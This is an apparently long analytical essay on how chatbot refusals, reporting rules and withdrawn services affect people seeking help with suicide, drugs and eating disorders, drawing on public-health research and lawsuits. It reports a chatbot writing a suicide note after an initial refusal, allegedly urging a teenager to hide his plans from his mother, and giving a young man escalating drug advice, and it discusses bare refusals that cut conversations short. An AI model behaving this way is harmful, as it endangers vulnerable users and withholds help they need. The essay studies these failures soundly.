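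Research on physical access is the best answer to that objection. *Suicide prevention strategies revisited* (Zalsman, Hawton and colleagues, 2016) reviewed ten years of studies and concluded that restricting access to lethal means reduces suicide, which it would not do if everyone switched to another method. Many suicidal crises are short, and an obstacle can delay a person until the worst has passed. Information is easier to replace than a physical object, so withholding it from a chatbot's reply probably has a smaller effect, but the person loses little by not having it.

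Together with the research on asking about suicide, this evidence supports a chatbot that declines to describe methods but keeps talking. It can ask whether the person is in danger now, what has happened, and whether they could put distance between themselves and anything they might use. A bare refusal also withholds the method, but it ends the rest of the conversation, which the evidence suggests is safe and perhaps helpful.

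### What happened when platforms blocked the words

Social media companies have withheld content on a far larger scale, and many users evaded the restrictions. In 2012, Instagram began to restrict hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders. Some tags no longer returned search results, and others brought up a warning. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had responded by misspelling the restricted tags, with more elaborate misspellings over time. Posts with the altered tags drew more likes and comments, and their content was more extreme.

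In *Secret Society 123*, Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016) found a similar problem with self-harm content on Instagram. Users had adopted terms that outsiders wouldn't recognise, and Instagram's warning appeared for only about a third of the relevant hashtags the researchers checked.

This is clear evidence of displacement, some of it to a worse place. It doesn't prove that the restrictions failed overall, because both studies looked at posts, not at how much any one person saw. Casual visitors who had never come across the altered spellings may have seen less of this material after the restrictions, while committed users, the people most at risk, may have seen as much as before or more. A company could find out by tracking individual accounts before and after a policy change.

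A chatbot can do more than a search page that returns no results, because it can withhold a starvation diet and ask about the person's eating in the same message. The person may still find the diet elsewhere, but they will first have had a chance to talk about their eating.

### What a chatbot can't hand over

The services in these studies gave people more than information. Insite has medical staff who can treat an overdose as it happens. A drug checker tests the actual sample, while a chatbot can only describe what such samples often contain. A chatbot therefore can't tell a user whether a particular pill is safe, and its most useful reply may be the address and opening hours of a checking service.

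Clients also meet the same staff repeatedly, so a person who ignores a counsellor on Monday may speak to her on Thursday. In Baltimore, the case managers who got people into treatment did practical work between conversations. The single motivational interview, which is about as much as one chat session could offer, had no measurable effect. Honest answers from a chatbot may therefore keep people safer without bringing them closer to treatment. The harm reduction studies suggest that such answers won't drive people away from treatment, but staff, transport and an available clinic place probably contributed a good deal to the increase in people entering it.

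## Evidence on fear of being watched or reported

A needle exchange or drug-checking service can only help people who admit that they use drugs, and many fear the consequences of admitting it. Researchers use the term "chilling effect" for cases where people avoid a lawful act, such as looking up a health topic, because they fear being watched, reported or judged. A chatbot's refusal might have this effect by implying that the topic is suspect and that someone may be monitoring the conversation.

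Two of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed described something like this fear. One said that after an open refusal, "you understand something you said is tripping the system". The other, an older man, worried about what the chatbot might do with his remark about one drink. He had previously found it easier to be honest with a chatbot than with a person who might judge him.

Annoyance is different from fear. The man who had come to see ChatGPT as a friend was angry at being refused, but he still wanted to talk. An annoyed user may put the same question to another chatbot, while a frightened one may keep using the first chatbot for recipes but never mention drinking again, to it or to anyone else. A company that saw only its own records could easily mistake fear for learning, since users also stop asking questions they know a chatbot won't answer. To identify fear, researchers would have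 to check whether people avoided the topic elsewhere too.

The wording of a refusal might affect how much people feel under suspicion. One user preferred the companion app Replika's "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", which blames a limitation of the software. That would be misleading if the company had deliberately blocked the topic, but a chatbot could truthfully say that the user has done nothing wrong.

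### Wikipedia and Google after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Because the news broke suddenly, researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after it.

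Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend to the months before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance and another to the months after, and measured the drop between them. He also looked at articles he expected readers to find less worrying.

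| Wikipedia articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
| --- | --- |
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | Just over 30% |
| The same articles without "Hamas" | Just under 25% |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive articles | 26% |
| Articles on domestic security agencies | 19%, not statistically significant |
| Articles on infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

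Penney removed the "Hamas" article because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Without it, monthly views rose before June 2013 and fell afterwards, which he took as a sign of a lasting effect. The June 2013 disclosures might explain about 10 percentage points of the fall, after allowing for the general drop in Wikipedia traffic.

The comparison with domestic security articles is less convincing than it looks, because a statistically significant 26% drop and a non-significant 19% drop may not differ reliably from each other. When Penney corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the gap widened to 25% against 7%, so the result depends a good deal on the statistical method. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would exaggerate the fall.

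Penney's study became evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA. In *Second Salzberg Declaration*, written for the government, Salzberg (2019) called Penney's model "deeply flawed". He argued that many of the flaws were easier to see when the articles were examined separately, but that the model also failed on the combined data. Penney had already defended his work in a reply, and the two never agreed.

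*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) examined weekly Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on questions such as whether searching for it could get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in June 2013, searches for terms rated as likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%.

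Their list also included "abortion", "depression", "eating disorder" and "suicide", which raters thought more likely than average to cause trouble with a friend. Searches for terms in this group fell outside the United States by about half a point on an index that averaged 13, but did not fall significantly inside the country. Marthews and Tucker gave no separate result for health terms, and the group also contained "strip club" and "white power", so the study can't show that people stopped looking up health problems.

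Marthews and Tucker checked for seasonal changes by repeating the analysis on 2012, and found no similar fall. However, the 2013 comparison terms included Google's 50 top searches of that year, some of which, such as "PlayStation 4" and "Nelson Mandela", drew much of their interest late in the year. This would make other searches appear to fall by comparison, and the 2012 check could not detect it. Comparing only the five weeks before and after the disclosures avoids most of this problem. In that window, searches for government-sensitive terms still fell in the United States, but the fall in personally sensitive terms elsewhere was only borderline.

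Even the stronger result was modest. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, a study of American web use from May 2013 to January 2014, found that interest in privacy rose only briefly and that few people adopted tools to hide their browsing. But avoiding a topic takes less effort than installing privacy software, so people could have avoided topics without installing the software.

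### When patients expect someone to be told

Studies of health care more directly address the fear that someone will pass on a disclosure. In 1997, Ford, Millstein and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 562 Californian teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. Some versions promised confidentiality and others did not mention it. Of the teenagers who heard a promise, 46.5% said they were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who did not. Those who heard a promise were also more willing to seek care in future (67% compared with 53%).

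Of the teenagers who heard a doctor explain when confidentiality would not apply, 62% said they would return, compared with 72% of those who heard an unconditional promise of confidentiality. This is unusually direct evidence that explaining a reporting rule can discourage people, although the appointment was imaginary and the teenagers reported only their intentions.

More people may avoid seeking help if their parents would be told. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Of these girls, 59% said they would stop using at least some sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking prescription contraceptives. Only 1% said they would stop having sex.

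Zavodny (2004) found that teenagers' share of births rose in an Illinois county, relative to nearby counties, after it began requiring parental consent for contraceptives in 1998. This may reflect a similar change in behaviour, but a single county's births could have changed for other reasons. Needing a parent's permission is also a bigger obstacle than knowing a parent will find out.

For adults, much of the evidence concerns domestic violence. Some American states require health workers to tell the police about injuries from abuse, and many professionals must report suspected harm to children. For *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 2,000 people who had contacted a national hotline. Over a third had avoided asking someone for help because they feared a report. Most of those whose situation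 had been reported said the report made it worse.

People who contact a hotline are not typical of all survivors. Those most afraid of reporting may never have called, and those whose reports went well may have had no reason to. Rodriguez, McLoughlin and colleagues (2001) had earlier found more support for reporting among women in emergency departments in California and Pennsylvania. Of the 140 women whose partners had abused them in the past year, 55.7% favoured mandatory reports to the police. Most of the rest wanted doctors to report only with the patient's consent.

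The two findings are compatible because a rule can have majority support and still deter a large minority. Asking for consent would suit many opponents, but it would not protect someone whose partner is pressuring them to refuse.

Similar fears put some people off crisis services. Among hesitant Koko users, 42.5% did not want the police called, and one interviewee avoided the 988 line.

### Punishing drug use in pregnancy

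Laws on drug use in pregnancy provide some of the best evidence on actual outcomes. Some American states treat such drug use as a crime, as child abuse or as grounds for detaining the woman. Others only require health workers to report it, and some do both.

Faherty, Kranz and colleagues (2019) studied about 4.6 million births in eight states between 2003 and 2014. They compared rates of neonatal abstinence syndrome, the withdrawal symptoms that some babies have after exposure to opioids in the womb, before and after states adopted these policies. The adjusted rate was 46 per 10,000 births without a punitive policy, 57 in the first full year after a state adopted one, and 60 in later years. Policies that required only reporting were not associated with the rate.

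Punishment therefore seems to do more harm than reporting alone, or at least reporting has no effect detectable in this outcome. The study did not measure whether women avoided care. The syndrome is also an imperfect measure of harm, because babies can develop it when their mothers take methadone as recommended treatment. Hospitals might have looked for it more carefully after a law changed, and states might have passed laws because drug use was already rising.

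A Tennessee law provides clearer evidence of what fear of prosecution might do. From 2014 to 2016, the state could prosecute women whose drug use in pregnancy harmed their babies. In *State-Created Fetal Harm*, Boone and McMichael (2021) compared Tennessee with similar states and linked the law to less prenatal care. They estimated that it led to 20 additional fetal deaths and 60 additional infant deaths in 2015. The exact numbers are uncertain because estimates for a single state depend heavily on the choice of comparison states, but both studies point towards harm from punishment.

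A pregnant woman who asks a chatbot about opioid withdrawal may not know who else could see her question. If the chatbot refuses, she may be less willing to ask a midwife. Nobody has tested this, and the risk that the midwife might report her probably deters her more than the chatbot does.

### What AI companies do with conversations

AI companies do sometimes report users. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers read conversations in which people seem to be planning to harm others, and may contact the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, to respect users' privacy. It was also considering letting people choose a contact whom ChatGPT could alert in severe cases.

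OpenAI's rules for teenagers go further. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to get an alert if OpenAI's reviewers see signs of acute distress. The company also said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

These rules are hard for users to predict. An adult who writes about suicide, a teenager who writes the same thing and an adult who threatens someone else may each get a different response. A user who has heard only that "ChatGPT calls the police" might reasonably expect any of these messages to be reported to the police.

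*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies under which major American AI companies refer private conversations to the authorities. It draws on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the expectations under which someone revealed it. By that standard, sharing a conversation can be wrong even when it is legal. The paper cites the Wikipedia and Google studies, which covered reading and searching rather than confiding in a chatbot.

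The available evidence suggests that people can worry about privacy and still reveal a lot to chatbots. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health shared sensitive details even though they worried about surveillance and prosecution. The chatbots' follow-up questions encouraged them to say more. The paper found no evidence that popular chatbots proactively monitor users, but noted that police can obtain records through legal demands. OpenAI does monitor users proactively by screening for threats, though the stated purpose is unrelated to reproductive health.

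In an experiment reported in *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and many revealed more than they needed to. When participants could edit their transcripts afterwards with help from AI, they disclosed less identifying information, and their answers were no less useful to the researchers. Perhaps some people would rather speak anonymously than stay silent, but reporting rules tend to remove that option.

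Neither study tested what happens when people learn that a company may report them. A survey of American school pupils by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2021) comes closer, because many schools use software that monitors what pupils type and alerts staff to signs of self-harm. In the survey, 58% of pupils agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because someone might be monitoring them, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Some of this caution may be harmless, such as not looking up games in class. No published survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI companies' reporting rules change what people tell chatbots.

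### The case for reporting

Someone who describes a plan to kill another person endangers a third party who can't consent to the risk. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. It then loosened its criteria for contacting them and said it would have reported the account under the new rules. A report would have given the police a chance to prevent the attack, though nobody can know whether they would have succeeded.

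In suicide cases, the argument for alerting emergency workers is that the crisis may pass if someone arrives in time. Facebook, which began using software to detect posts about suicide before chatbots were common, said in 2018 that it had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year. It did not publish what happened to them, so the figure doesn't show how many lives the visits saved, how many people were in no danger, or how many came away more afraid to speak.

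Evidence from crisis lines suggests that reporting people against their wishes is often unnecessary. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk of suicide. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe on 76.4% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6%. Counsellors can try persuasion before resorting to coercion, but a company that reviews a conversation after the user has logged off has fewer options.

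Reporting could also backfire. Many American states require therapists to act when a patient threatens someone, often by warning the intended victim. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients might have stopped confessing violent thoughts, or therapists might have avoided patients and questions that could create a legal duty. Therapists who did so would resemble a chatbot that refuses to discuss a subject because its maker fears liability. But states adopt laws for many reasons, and one study of homicide rates can't establish either explanation.

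Whether a reporting rule leads more people to help depends partly on how many people it silences and how many of those find help anyway. In an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in crisis would confide in a chatbot that never reports anyone, and 320 of them would go on to reach human help. Under a reporting rule, suppose half of those who still confide reach help, but only 20% of those who now stay silent do. The rule would increase the total if it silenced fewer than 60% of people. If only 5% of silent people reached help, that limit would fall to 40%. The calculation treats a police visit as help, which is generous.

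### Separating refusals from surveillance

No study isolates a chilling effect of refusals. The Wikipedia and Google studies measured reactions to news about government surveillance, and the health care studies measured reactions to reporting or punishment. Tang and colleagues' interviews show that a refusal can make a user feel watched, but not that anyone later avoided asking a health question for that reason.

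A refusal might have a weaker chilling effect than the 2013 disclosures did, because most refusals do not mention the authorities. The effect might also be stronger, because a refusal responds to something the person has just typed, while the disclosures were about everyone.

Instagram may offer a way to study the effect of being reported separately from the effect of being blocked. It already blocked searches for terms associated with suicide and self-harm when its owner, Meta, announced in February 2026 that it would also alert parents whose teenagers repeatedly tried such searches. If Meta let researchers compare how searches changed on supervised and unsupervised accounts after the alerts began, they could estimate how much the alerts reduced searching beyond the effect of the block. They would also need to ask the teenagers whether they had found help elsewhere, since a fall in searches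 could mean that they had talked to a parent or learned to hide the problem.

To isolate the effect of refusals, researchers could have adult volunteers ask a chatbot a mildly sensitive health question. The chatbot would be randomly assigned to answer, to decline because it lacks the knowledge, or to decline because the question breaks a rule. All three groups would get the same accurate statement that nobody will report them. The researchers could then offer each person a free, anonymous session with a nurse and see whether they raise the subject. If people who were told the question broke a rule raised it less often than people who were told the chatbot lacked the knowledge, annoyance at not getting an answer would be an unlikely explanation, because both groups had been refused.

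## Individual cases and withdrawn chatbots

A chat log records what someone asked, how the chatbot replied and when the person came back, so it lets researchers trace what happens after a refusal further than a survey does. The logs that reporters and lawyers have described in most detail belong to three young Americans who had used ChatGPT for months and died in 2025.

| Person | What they brought to ChatGPT | How it replied | What they did next | Who else knew |
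| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29 | Suicidal thoughts, and later a request for a suicide note | Sympathy and referrals; it refused to write the note, then wrote it | Kept using the chatbot; whether she called a crisis line is unknown | Her parents knew part of it; her therapist did not |
| Adam Raine, 16 | Suicidal thoughts and attempts | Referrals, mixed with replies that his parents say encouraged him | Kept using the chatbot and tried to get his mother to notice | Disputed |
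| Sam Nelson, 19 | How to take a drug without overdosing | A refusal with referral, and in later conversations drug advice | Left at once, then came back for 18 months | At least one friend, and his mother in the last month |

### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg had more support than many people who confide in a chatbot. NPR reports that she had moved in with her parents, and that her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She used ChatGPT mostly for recipes and job applications, but she had also given it instructions from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told Stephanie Hepburn on the podcast CrisisTalk that Rottenberg had written to Harry saying she would kill herself after Thanksgiving. Rottenberg died more than two months after the holiday, so there was time for someone to step in.

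According to Speaking of Suicide (2025), Reiley says ChatGPT advised her daughter, Rottenberg, to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people she loved. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points. The advice to get professional help was also of little use because Rottenberg was already seeing a therapist and hiding her suicidal thoughts from her. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, criticized how ChatGPT handled this, which she thought "really warranted an exploration of why". Reiley now believes her daughter hid the thoughts out of shame.

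In an August 2025 essay for The New York Times, Reiley wrote that her daughter told her parents in December that she was suicidal, but assured them they need not worry. So the chatbot did not stop her from telling them, though she may have described how bad things were only to the chatbot.

The log also shows that ChatGPT at first declined to write a suicide note, but she asked again and it eventually wrote one. If it had kept refusing, her parents would not have received a note that Reiley says did not sound like her daughter. It is much less clear that a firmer refusal would have led her to turn to someone, because she had people to go to throughout.

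In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature that addresses this kind of secrecy. Users can name a trusted contact, who must agree to the role. If reviewers see a serious safety concern, the contact gets a short message without details of the chat. The company told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that users can bypass the feature by opening another account, and that a friend who declines the role could add to a person's distress.

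### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes him telling ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew of his suicide attempts. It also says he tried to get his mother to notice an injury and told the chatbot he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him. By the family's account, ChatGPT urged him to keep that evidence hidden. After he had a hard conversation with his mother about his mental health, it told him that it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain.

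OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. OpenAI also quoted him as saying that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him.

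Both sides agree that ChatGPT made referrals. The family's complaint describes "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", after which the conversation carried on. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software also flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that figure and the count of referrals are both right, there was at least one referral for roughly every four flagged messages. A count of referrals, like the one California will require, would not show that ChatGPT was also allegedly advising him against talking to his mother.

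The two accounts of who knew are more compatible than they look. A teenager can drop hints to several people, feel that they ignored him, and still have told nobody about an attempt. If he did reach out, he had followed the advice, but the other person did not understand what he was telling them. A chatbot that had asked how those conversations went might have helped him put it more plainly.

In their complaint, the Raines also allege that ChatGPT originally refused outright to answer questions about self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. They say the company loosened its rules again in February 2025. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and the family attributes the increase to the change.

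That inference is weak. He started using ChatGPT regularly after the first change, so his records can't show how he would have responded to the old refusals. The second change came while his condition was getting worse, and his decline alone could explain the extra messages. OpenAI, however, has records of a very large number of users from before and after May 2024. If the dates in the complaint are right, the company could check whether people who mentioned suicide wrote less, came back less often or moved to other subjects under the stricter rule. It could not check whether they found help elsewhere.

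Outsiders can't yet check much of this. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A Washington Post article from that month, which Currier (2025) quotes, relied on an analysis of the account that the family's lawyers had supplied.

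### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson's case contains the clearest refusal of the three. In November 2023, when he was 18, he asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a herbal drug, would have a strong effect. He said he wanted to avoid an overdose and could not find much information online. According to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), the chatbot replied that it could not give guidance on using substances and told him to see a health professional. Eleven seconds later he wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then", and closed the tab.

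Researchers who looked only at that conversation would have recorded that he left. But he returned to the subject repeatedly over the next 18 months, and the safeguards failed. ChatGPT gave him detailed advice on taking drugs and sometimes encouraged him to take more. A study of refusals therefore needs a long follow-up, because someone who leaves annoyed may return to the same chatbot weeks later.

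The case does not support a simple rule of either refusing or answering. The first reply left out the danger signs, although the teenager had asked how to stay safe, and the referral seems to have meant nothing to him. The later replies were far worse. Two weeks before he died, Nelson asked about a symptom he did not want to worry about. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would not have answered without discussing the dangers, and that he would have told Nelson his worry was justified. The harm reduction studies also point towards answering with the warning included.

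ChatGPT sometimes gave good advice. In May 2025, a friend used Nelson's account to ask about a possible overdose, and the chatbot called it a life-threatening emergency and urged the friend to get help. Nelson survived, but questions about drugs kept coming from his account for the next ten hours, and the replies became less careful.

Later that month, a year and a half after the refusal, he told his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, about his drug and alcohol use. She took him to a clinic, which gave him a phone number for booking a psychiatrist. He died the next day from a combination of alcohol, a sedative and kratom. The published logs don't show whether ChatGPT delayed his conversation with his mother. He had once asked it whether an antidepressant might help him talk to his parents, which suggests that he had wanted to talk to them for some time.

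His family sued OpenAI in May 2026. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, Turner-Scott says the chatbot ignored the growing risk and did not actively encourage her son to seek help. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, which is no longer available.

### People who followed a referral

Some people call a helpline after a chatbot suggests it. P Jawahar Lal Nehru, a senior psychologist at the Hyderabad centre of Tele-MANAS, India's government mental health helpline, told South First (*Youngsters turn to AI for mental health*, 2026) that callers say they discussed everything with ChatGPT and it finally suggested they ring. Gabrielle Shaw, who heads Britain's National Association for People Abused in Childhood, told the Irish Examiner (*ChatGPT driving rise in reports of ‘satanic’ organised ritual abuse, say experts*) that callers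 to its support line had said the same over the previous six months to a year. Shaw noted mixed feelings about people using AI as therapy, but thought that a route into support "has to be a good thing".

These accounts show that a chatbot's referral can lead to a call, which none of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents reported. Neither helpline said how many callers chatbots had referred. The Tele-MANAS centre that covers Hyderabad took 71,427 calls in 2024 and 60,306 in 2025, so any callers ChatGPT sent were too few to increase the yearly total. Helplines also hear only from people who followed the referral, just as courts hear mostly from families whose cases ended badly.

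Nehru's callers had talked to ChatGPT at length before it suggested the helpline, so their experience supports answering with a referral but can't show that a refusal would have worked as well. South First also describes interviews with 20 students in the Indian state of Karnataka. One was upset when a safety message stopped the conversation: "It felt like being cut off when I needed to continue." Another had used ChatGPT to rehearse a talk with their parents and felt prepared when the real one came. Rickwood's model would predict this kind of practice at expression, which happened because the chatbot continued the conversation.

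### Why these cases can't show how common anything is

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a particular response to a refusal is possible. Nelson, according to the chat log, left after a refusal and later returned to the same chatbot and got worse advice, while the helpline callers followed a referral. To learn how common each response is, researchers would need information about everyone who met a refusal, including people whose experiences would not make the news.

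Lawsuits are an especially skewed sample, because someone who was refused, called a relative and felt better has nothing to sue over. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases against the company, a tiny fraction of the people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

The skew also makes harm from answers much easier to see in court records than harm from refusals, whichever is more common. When a chatbot gives a reckless answer, it leaves pages of evidence for a family to find. If someone died after a bare refusal, the family might find a two-line exchange in which the chatbot appeared to behave responsibly, and would probably never connect it with the death.

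The cases also don't show what effect a different reply would have had. Reiley may be right that her daughter would have opened up without the chatbot, but people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before ChatGPT existed.

Recoveries are just as hard to interpret. The Boston Globe (2025) describes a graduate student named DiNello whose mental health improved while spending time with a group of AI companions. She was also seeing a psychiatrist, so the AI companions may or may not have contributed. The newspaper noted that the companions exist only on OpenAI's servers, so they might not always be available.

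### When Replika changed overnight

Companies sometimes remove a chatbot or one of its functions for everyone at once. This avoids part of the selection problem, because it affects people who were doing well as well as people in crisis. But a removal is less targeted than a refusal, and users know it isn't a response to them personally.

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. When users tried to continue, their companions deflected by changing the subject. Many users were distressed, and moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services.

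*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that after the update, users felt their companion had become someone else, and that this feeling was associated with mourning and with valuing the new version less. The forum posts show how upset the most attached users were, but not how the average user felt. Maples and colleagues (2024) had earlier surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. For people like them, a sudden change in the chatbot could matter a good deal.

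Luka restored the feature in March for people who had joined before February. If distress rose when the feature disappeared and fell when it came back, a seasonal trend or an unrelated event would be an unlikely cause. Researchers with the company's records could also count the users who left while the feature was gone and did not return.

Some Replika users moved to rival apps, among them Soulmate, which shut down that September. Jaime Banks surveyed Soulmate's users for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Some grieved as if a person had died, and some tried to recreate the same companion on another platform. The survey is some of the best evidence of where people go when a chatbot disappears, but these users were attached to a particular companion, unlike someone with a single question about a rash.

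### Teenagers and Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2025, facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It limited them to two hours a day in the meantime and offered them tools for making stories instead. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, and the company said less than 10% were minors, so the ban might have affected up to two million young people.

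No public figures appear to show where the teenagers went. They could have turned to ChatGPT, a companion app with weaker rules or their friends, and some probably claimed to be adults and stayed. Researchers could estimate the ban's effect by comparing 17-year-olds, who lost the chatbot, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference at 18 in how many had talked to a parent, a counsellor or another chatbot would probably be due to the ban. Teenagers who lied about their age would make the ban's effect look smaller than it was.

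### The eating disorders helpline

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, closed its helpline and withdrew a chatbot within days of each other. In March, shortly after the helpline's staff voted to form a union, the charity told them the service would end. It cited long waits and the legal risk from growing numbers of callers in crisis. The helpline had dealt with nearly 70,000 people and families in the previous year. The charity planned to offer visitors other resources, including Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. At the end of May, users reported that Tessa had given them weight-loss advice, and the charity took it offline.

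Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) tested Tessa in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it worried less about their weight and shape over the next six months than those on a waiting list. But that version followed a fixed script, and the company running Tessa later added generative AI. And the trial tested prevention, whereas many people who contact a helpline are already ill or are looking for treatment for a relative.

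The charity directed people to a screening questionnaire and to other organisations, some of which run their own helplines. Those organisations could have counted how many of their new callers had used the old service, but none seems to have published a count. Even a large increase in calls would not show how many other people gave up or went to a forum that promotes extreme dieting.

### Illinois

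After Illinois's ban on AI therapy took effect in August 2025, some products became unavailable there but remained available in neighboring states. The Associated Press reported that Ash, a mental health support app, blocked new users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. Other companies changed how they described their products or waited for the state to clarify the law. ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as therapy, stayed available.

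Illinois is in theory the cleanest of these natural experiments because its ban stops at the state border. The 988 crisis line publishes monthly figures by state, so researchers could compare calls from Illinois with calls from its neighbours before and after the ban. They would probably find no difference, because few people used the blocked apps and those who did could switch to ChatGPT immediately. A survey of people who tried to sign up for Ash would be more informative. If most of them turned to a general chatbot instead, the law will have moved them away from a product designed for mental health.
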